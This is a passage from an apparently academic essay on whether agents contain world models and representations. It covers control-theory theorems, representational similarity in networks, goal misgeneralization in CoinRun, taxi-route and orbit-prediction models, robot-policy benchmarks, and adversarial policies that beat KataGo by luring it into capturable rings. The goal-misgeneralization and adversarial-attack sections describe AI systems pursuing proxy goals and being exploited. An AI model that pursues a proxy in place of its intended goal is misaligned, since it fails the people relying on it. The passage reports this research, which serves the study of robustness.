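A doorstop also qualifies as a good regulator, since it keeps a door open. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose internal state therefore changes with the evidence. The alternating agent falls between these cases, because its attributed belief changes, but never in response to evidence.

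Virgo and colleagues expect many simple agents, such as Beer's circle-catcher, to fall between the doorstop and the detective. If Beer's agent moved in discrete steps, an observer would attribute to each state of its network a belief consisting of the combinations of shape and position from which the agent would succeed. If, from a given state, the agent would catch a circle at some position but avoid a diamond at the same position, the belief would include both possibilities. An observer can therefore attribute beliefs to the agent even if no part of its network stands for a circle.

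So successful control guarantees that an observer can attribute some model to the agent, but that model may be as trivial as the doorstop's. To find out whether it is, the observer has to know how the agent's internal states change. Whether a non-trivial model of this kind counts as a representation depends on how representation is defined, which van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed about.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

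The agents discussed so far have one or two fixed tasks. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour does not require an agent to learn representations of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this could hold for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and these probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

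The agent has a policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. A goal can consist of several subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. It can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate every transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

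√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals up to depth 51 and at most 0.05 for goals up to depth 201. An agent that succeeds half as often as possible (δ = 0.5) must handle goals of depth 101 for the error to be at most 0.1. Rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.01, an optimal agent at depth 51 may give an estimate that is wrong by 0.02, which is twice *P*, so the agent may not need to know whether the event ever happens.

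The observer extracts the estimates by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to step to the right works 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The robot can start with action *a* and then make ten attempts of which at most *k* succeed, or start with action *b* and then make ten of which more than *k* succeed. Its first action commits it to one of these alternatives, so the observer does not need to watch the attempts.

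When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35 per cent and the chance of more is 65 per cent, so an optimal robot starts with *b*. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62 per cent, so it starts with *a*. The observer takes the value of *k* at which the robot switches, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts to get an estimate of 0.65. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but its competence limits how far off the switch can be.

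Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and then offered them bets of increasing depth. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and did not improve after that. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. The procedure worked even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

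This experiment is weaker evidence for the general claim than it may appear, because each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to that model, so the results show that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

The theorem also has an exception for agents that consider only the next step. To choose the action most likely to reach a desired state immediately, an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy doesn't constrain any transition probability. Their proof uses a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any of their possible values.

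The procedure cannot be applied to an agent with only one task, like Beer's, because an observer cannot offer the agent alternative goals. It therefore does not rule out Brooks's view of agents with a narrow range of tasks.

### Randomness, partial views and uneven abilities

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never acts at random and can see the whole state of its world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. For the proof to apply to an agent that chooses at random, the agent must be more than half as successful as the best possible agent. Otherwise it could toss a coin for every bet and still be competent enough, and we could infer nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences of subgoals are enough, whereas the original proof used goals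 with a great many.

Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension to agents with a partial view. Even an agent that always senses the same thing must know the transition probabilities to choose the right bet. After that it can move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make the required number of attempts. It may achieve its goal without ever being able to tell. This happens because the goals concern the true states of the world. If they concerned only what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

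In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a capable agent must remember. Suppose two equally common histories leave the agent with the same present input. After one, betting on L would succeed 90 per cent of the time and betting on R 10 per cent. After the other, the odds are reversed. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet on L equally often after each. Its average success rate is then 50 per cent, when it could have been 90 per cent. An agent that does much better must therefore have a different memory state after each history.

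This conclusion does concern internal states, and it requires good performance only on average, not on every goal. But it applies only to differences the agent has to bet on. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states if its goals never test the difference, so a trained network can do well on a limited set of tasks even if its model of the world is incoherent.

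In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. A goal can require an agent to repeat its weakest step many times. If its chance of success at that step is 90 per cent of the best possible, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is only 12 per cent of the best possible. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent with any weakness will fall below any fixed standard if the goals are deep enough. The proof covers only agents that choose each action from the goal and the present state, not from past events.

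They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Where the agent passes and its failure rate is low, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is faster than in Richens's theorem. However, their algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input to check the agent's choices. An examiner can use it to confirm that an agent understands a transition the examiner already understands, but not to learn anything new about the world.

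### Policy and internal structure

Even within machine learning, the term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. It can refer to a learned simulator, for example, or to a model that generates video. The theorems differ at least as much:

| Theorem | What counts as a model | Where the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A function from the system's states to the regulator's actions | In the regulator's behaviour |
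| Wonham | States that change in the same way as the source of the signal | Inside the controller |
| Wentworth | Stored information equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states | In the agent's memory |
| Virgo and colleagues | A set of possible environment states for each internal state | In an observer's interpretation of the agent |
| Richens and colleagues | Estimates of the transition probabilities | In the agent's policy |
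| Nayebi | Memory that differs when the right predictions differ | In the agent's memory |

Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also argue that a network's internal activity must encode the model, because that activity determines the policy. The information does have to be somewhere in the network, but it could be in the fixed connections, which turn each goal into an action, much as the category boundary in Woolford and Egbert's agent lay in its fixed function. The network would then need no internal state that stands for any of the transition probabilities.

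*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not given their task and have to work it out from experience. Such an agent can hold what it has learned about its particular world only in its memory, since it has no other way to tell which world it is in. Richens's agent, by contrast, is given each goal, and an observer recovers its model by varying the goals.

A large enough table could also pass the test, like Block's machine that stores conversations. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions, so a table covering bets at 50 values of *k* for each transition would need 100,000 entries. The agent would also need rules for getting from any state to any other. An observer could recover accurate probabilities from this table, even though the agent using it would never predict what an action would do.

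An experimenter could distinguish this agent from one that plans with a model, even if the two have made identical choices so far, by changing the effects of their actions. Suppose a robot's right wheel starts to slip, and the robot discovers this while pursuing one goal. If it plans with a single estimate of how well the wheel works, it should immediately choose differently for every other goal that depends on that wheel. If it uses a table and corrects only the entries for goals it has tried since the slip began, it will keep making its old choices for the rest.

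## Do two networks that behave alike represent the world alike?

A robot that plans with a model and a robot that looks up its choices in a table can act identically until a wheel starts to slip. Even very small networks can be more alike than that, with the same layout and the same output for every possible input, and still differ in their internal activity.

### The same outputs from different hidden patterns

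Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs. The matrix W<sub>1</sub> holds the connection strengths from the inputs to the hidden neurons, and W<sub>2</sub> holds those from the hidden neurons to the outputs. For an input *x*, the hidden pattern is W<sub>1</sub>*x* and the output is W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>*x*.

Now choose any matrix A that has an inverse A<sup>−1</sup>, a matrix that undoes its effect. Replace W<sub>1</sub> with AW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>. The output is then

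W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>AW<sub>1</sub>*x* = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>*x*

which is the same as before, whatever *x* is.

Suppose the original network copies its input, so that W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are both the identity matrix. The skewed network in the table uses A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second number of a pair to the first. The rotated network uses an A that turns every hidden pattern by 45 degrees.

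| | Original | Skewed | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pattern for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Hidden pattern for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Cosine between the two patterns | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Outputs | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The cosine measures how similar two patterns are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Recordings of the hidden neurons would show that the two inputs produce unrelated patterns in the original network and similar ones in the skewed network. Nobody could discover this difference from the outputs. A stateless agent would behave the same way in any environment with either network as its controller, because its body and surroundings respond only to the outputs.

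### When the task determines the hidden patterns

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way a two-layer linear network can do a task with the least possible error. In most of these solutions, the task places almost no constraint on the hidden patterns. For a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, they found connections that achieved the least possible error while the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

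Such arbitrary hidden patterns need not make these linear networks do badly on new data, because the output for any input depends only on the product W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>. For the same reason, noise in the inputs does not favour orderly patterns.

Noise in the connections does. Hidden activity multiplies any disturbance in W<sub>2</sub>, and W<sub>2</sub> multiplies any disturbance in W<sub>1</sub>, so the network suffers least if its hidden activity and output connections are both small. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error increases with

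‖W<sub>1</sub>X‖² + ‖W<sub>2</sub>‖²

where X contains all the inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. This comes to 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network, 3 + 3 = 6 for the skewed one and 4 again for the rotated one.

Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least affected by such noise can differ only by rotations and reflections of their hidden patterns. Single neurons may respond quite differently, as in the rotated network, but the training data determine the similarities between patterns, which are the same in all these networks. In the hierarchy task, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar patterns. Keeping the connections as small as possible also fixes the similarities, but generally at different values, which partly reflect how similar the inputs were.

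Nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, taken together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The altered network still put every training image in the same class. They also made changes that left every output the same, such as adding neurons whose outgoing connections had zero strength. Noise in the connections harmed these enlarged networks more, presumably because it let the added neurons affect the output.

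The proof shows which hidden patterns are possible, but not which ones learning produces. Before the researchers altered the digit network, its patterns reflected the classes of digits, so an experimenter should not expect learning to produce arbitrary patterns like the elephant. Connections in a nervous system also fluctuate, which may favour orderly patterns in animals. A shared pattern of similarities may therefore be evidence that two systems share a constraint such as noise, as well as a task.

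The same freedom may help explain why an animal's neural responses to a stimulus can drift over time while its behaviour stays stable. Braun and colleagues gradually moved a linear network from one perfect solution to another. A probe trained on the initial hidden patterns soon began to fail, though the network's outputs had not changed.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that nobody had altered for the demonstration. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning the position of each pixel into a colour. Users looked at 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the parents' networks to make the next 15, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The search was open-ended because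 users had no set target and chose whatever interested them. One series of choices produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random connections, to draw the skull. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections a little to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps the two pictures looked identical. Each input is a pixel's position, so a picture shows its network's response to every position in the frame, and no test within the frame could tell the networks apart.

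Each hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation.

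They then changed one connection at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing one connection opened the skull's mouth and changing another made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The same contrast appeared in networks that drew a butterfly and an apple; changing one connection in the bred apple network only swung the stem.

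These tests change a network's connections, which stay fixed while it draws, rather than its internal states. They therefore show what the network could easily become, but not what any neuron represents while the network draws the skull. Kumar and colleagues care about what a network could easily become because they think it affects how well the network generalises and learns. A network that encodes symmetry once can apply it to a new face, while one that has learned each side separately may have to learn both again.

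Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence for this in large language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it did not use one procedure for both. GPT-4 got both right, and they accept that we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it had acquired a single procedure or just learned more cases.

### What happens when the networks learn something new

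Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the prediction about learning. In their simplest experiment, networks had to compute |*x*|, the size of a number regardless of its sign. Some networks were built by hand from the formula

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

so they were symmetric for every *x*. Others had learned the function by gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds using only positive numbers, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, 20 times over. They then measured the error on negative numbers. The hand-built networks had forgotten much less, provided that the slope changed in at least five small steps. When the retraining target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit their symmetry, this advantage disappeared.

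The skull networks gave similar results. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them to open and close the mouth, using only pixels from that part of the picture. The rest of the face stayed intact in the bred network but gradually deteriorated in the trained one. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, both networks forgot a great deal.

The open mouth came from changing one of the bred network's own connections, which might have made the comparison unfair. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to produce a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The bred network again forgot less, although they report that some other targets made this way did not work as well. Two networks that behave alike can therefore behave differently after the same further training, but which one does better depends on whether the training suits its internal organisation.

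### Is the disorder real, and is it inevitable?

The rotated linear network gives a reason not to judge a network by its single neurons. Both of its neurons respond to both inputs, yet its hidden patterns are as orderly as the original's. The trained skull network might also be orderly when viewed through the right combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing its activity along the main directions in which it varied, and found only slightly more order. Their second test, which does not depend on the choice of axes, answers the objection well. When they changed random combinations of connections, the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still became distorted.

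The disorder is unlikely to come from the unusual mix of neuron types that Picbreeder used, because it also appeared in networks with only the standard type.

Gradient descent does not always produce this disorder, however. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left. This reduced one network from 5,477 connections to 343, and its remaining neurons had clearer and more symmetric patterns. Other ways of pruning to the same size did not have this effect. Removing near-duplicates worked best at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

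In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. The resulting network drew a nearly identical butterfly with much more regular hidden patterns. On modular division, a different task, the same method cut the training needed to solve new problems to about a twelfth. This supports a link between regular hidden activity and generalisation, though the added training term could have helped in some other way.

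Kumar and colleagues limited their claim to conventional training towards a fixed target. They suspect that the target matters more than the algorithm, because in an earlier experiment Picbreeder's own algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. One of the resulting networks drew a skull, which changed smoothly when the researchers varied the network's connections, but the network had no separate controls for the mouth or eyes.

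### Evidence that networks converge

The skull networks each learned a single picture. Networks that learn from large collections of images or text may have less freedom in how they represent things, because the same connections have to serve many purposes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations in such networks are becoming more alike. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more similar in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart, although one kind receives pictures and the other text. They proposed that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

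Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to a shared model. Larger networks offer more opportunities for chance agreement, especially if researchers compare many layers and keep the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in overall similarity with model size then largely disappeared, but larger models still had more nearest neighbours in common.

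Items can have the same nearest neighbours in two networks even when the distances between them differ. For example, one network might place three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another might place them at 0, 1 and 10. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third item is much further from the others in the second network.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove the overall trend when applied to the best match across layers. They therefore consider overall convergence between networks an open question.

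Shared architecture can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of similarity, models with random connections scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made them less alike. This undermines a high score as evidence of learning, but it does not show that architecture alone makes trained models alike. They may share something they have learned, while untrained models may score highly because they pass on similarities already in the input.

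*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that researchers who rely on alignment scores alone may mistake spurious correlations for representations, and asks for an analysis of how each system uses its internal states.

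We can test use by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If we connect the hidden neurons of the skewed linear network directly to the outputs of the original, the input (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is wrong. If we insert A<sup>−1</sup> between them, the combined network gives the correct output for every input. So whether the two networks count as having the same representation depends partly on how much transformation we allow between them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses both this test and a comparison of nearest neighbours to study networks that predict the effects of actions. Convergence had been largely unexplored in such networks.

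### Twenty-six circuits for one interaction

With closed-loop agents, "behaving alike" usually means only succeeding equally well at a task. This is a weaker condition than giving the same output for every input, because an agent can succeed without ever encountering most of the inputs it could receive.

Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, evolved pairs of agents that had to find each other on a ring 600 units around and stay close together. Each agent could also meet a fixed object and a "shadow" of its partner, which stayed a constant distance from the partner but could not sense anything. All three affected the agent's single sensor in the same way, so the agent could distinguish its partner only by how the encounter went. The two agents in a pair had identical continuous-time recurrent neural networks of two, three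 or four neurons.

Out of 300 evolutionary runs, 34 produced circuits that scored above 0.99, where 1 means the agents always find each other and stay together. Merritt and colleagues retested these circuits from 36,000 starting conditions, and 26 still scored above 0.99. These 26 used two visible strategies. In 18, the agents crossed a few times and then stayed close without crossing again. In the other eight, they kept crossing back and forth.

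Merritt and colleagues analysed one of these eight in detail. The agent reverses direction when its sensor comes on, loses contact, and turns back. It repeats this for about three turns at a fixed object and fewer at a shadow. Its partner behaves the same way, so the two keep interacting.

Like Beer, Merritt and colleagues also held the sensory input constant to find where the neurons would settle. At intermediate values, the activity repeated in a cycle instead of settling. This cycle plays no crucial role in the agents' back-and-forth movement, which comes from the sensor switching on and off as the agents pass each other. Only four of the eight circuits that keep crossing have such a cycle, as do four of the other 18. Agents with nearly the same score and the same visible strategy can therefore have quite different internal dynamics. It is unclear whether they also differ in what they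 represent, because Merritt and colleagues did not look for representations in them.

The differences appeared when they paired each agent with one that had a different circuit. Some of these pairs scored a perfect 1, while others did no better than chance (about 0.5). The average was 0.78 for three-neuron circuits and 0.84 for four-neuron circuits. One pair scored 1 or 0.67 depending on which side of the ring each agent was on.

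Neither the agents' strategies nor the presence of a rhythm predicted which pairs would succeed. In the manuscript, circuits with more similar parameters did somewhat better together, but Merritt and colleagues are cautious about this result. According to the published abstract, genetic distance did not predict performance.

They also paired the agent they had analysed with a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate and could not sense anything. The agent kept crossing the decoy, as if it had found a partner, at many combinations of rate and distance. Oddly, these combinations did not include the rate and distance of the agent's own usual movement.

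## How can a trained agent perform well without the concept its behaviour suggests?

Merritt and colleagues' agents met only partners with the same circuit as their own during evolution, so nothing favoured a more general ability to find partners. Training a neural network has the same limitation, because it rewards correct outputs only in the situations it includes.

Suppose a network can respond either to the property its trainers have in mind or to a cue that usually accompanies it. If the two call for different actions in a fraction *q* of training situations, and following the cue loses *c* points in each of those situations, then following the cue lowers the average score by *q* × *c*. If *q* is zero, both earn the same training score, and the network will tend to learn whichever is easier.

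In a closed-loop agent, *q* also depends on how the agent behaves. For example, a driver who always takes the quickest route can be wrong about the back streets and never find out.

### Game agents that ignore the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and earns points for reaching a coin. Every level had a different layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal.

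An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference suggests that the trained agent picked up nearly all of its coins in passing, rather than because it had partly learned to look for them.

During training, the agents could have been running to the right or heading for the end wall, since both would produce the same behaviour. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached it, the agent carried on through. The agents also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to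 it. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different cues, neither of which was the coin.

A cue can guide an agent's behaviour even if it is only loosely tied to the reward. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected keys they could not use, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

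Sometimes it is not even clear that the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, so an observer who concluded that the agent had the concept of a yellow line would have assumed too much.

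CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of their training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to pursue them anywhere. Such networks can evidently learn to seek coins, but the original training did not require it. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models does not exclude this kind of failure, because it applies only to agents that succeed at many goals, and these agents had one.

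### Legal turns and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was given as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction without being given a map. When a network generates a route, each direction it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a simple closed loop.

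One network was trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. Given new pairs, it produced the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, and nearly all its turns were legal. A probe identified the current intersection from the network's internal activity in 91 per cent of cases.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that an agent represents the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

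The researchers therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10. Another network, trained on 91 million random journeys, scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from this second network's routes contained streets whose directions did not match their labels and streets that would have had to pass over others. Occasional errors did not explain these flaws, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

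They also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random journeys | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes used in training had about 40 steps on average, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour in roughly a third of routes. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The other network had been trained on routes with many odd turns, and it performed well until detours became very frequent.

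That performance is surprising for a network with an impossible map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of the network trained on random journeys and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan, and interventions showed that the network uses it to navigate. The errors came from the mechanisms that track the network's position on the map and guide it from there. A map drawn from a network's routes therefore cannot show whether the network's internal map is wrong or the network has lost its place on a correct one.

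This corrects the 2024 conclusion for one network, but not for the shortest-route network, which handled detours far worse. The training method matters as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random journeys but also trained a network to predict its own next internal state. This network's routes implied a more consistent map, and it handled frequent detours better.

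### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also explained why and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's laws. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999).

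The test was to teach the network something new from a few examples. A network organised around Newton's laws should easily learn to give the force on a planet, which is

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of planet and sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After further training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

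The comparison is uneven because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The network was given only positions, so even if it had learned Newton's laws perfectly, it would have had difficulty predicting the force on an unfamiliar planet. This objection applies less to the test on our own solar system, where the network could have learned each planet's mass from the sample forces.

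*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is unclear why the network failed, and looks for the built-in tendencies that would guide a network towards the right physics. An earlier network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed the same moves as the real one. The original training rewarded this, since boards with the same legal moves call for the same output. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves requires.

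### Circular groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every free point next to it. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

The opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The opponent was not good at Go in general, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick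 from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

Self-play may explain why this weakness persisted. KataGo's training opponent shared it, so neither side was likely to build rings in order to capture them, and the positions that would have exposed the error rarely arose.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained opponents:

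- Against the KataGo network of May 2024, which had trained on ring positions, a new opponent won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an opponent against each other for nine rounds. The last opponent still won 42 per cent of games at the same level of search. A separately trained opponent won 81 per cent when KataGo used 512 steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so this defence did make attacks harder.
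- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It lost 78 per cent of games to an opponent trained against it.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside, but people find all of them easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent circular shapes, which amateurs easily learn. The results are strong evidence that the programs lack a general concept of a ring that they can use in play, but weaker evidence that nothing inside them detects rings. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a position in which a single changed stone broke it, and found clear differences in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. These parts may respond to the ring itself or only reflect the mistaken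 judgement that the ring is safe.

KataGo's main developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. If so, KataGo has a concept of a safe group, but the concept is too narrow. The vision transformer was also defeated, so the weakness does not require convolution, but a transformer could learn a local method too.

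### Robots that reach for the usual place

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. By 2025 several of these models succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start.

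When the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task, the success rates of three leading models fell to almost zero, though π0.5 achieved the best result with moved objects, 38 per cent, on one group of tasks. The robots tended to reach for the place where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there, it picked up the soup.

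Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested ten models. Three of them show how uneven the effects were (success rates in per cent):

| Model | Original tasks | New camera angle | New starting pose of the arm | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |

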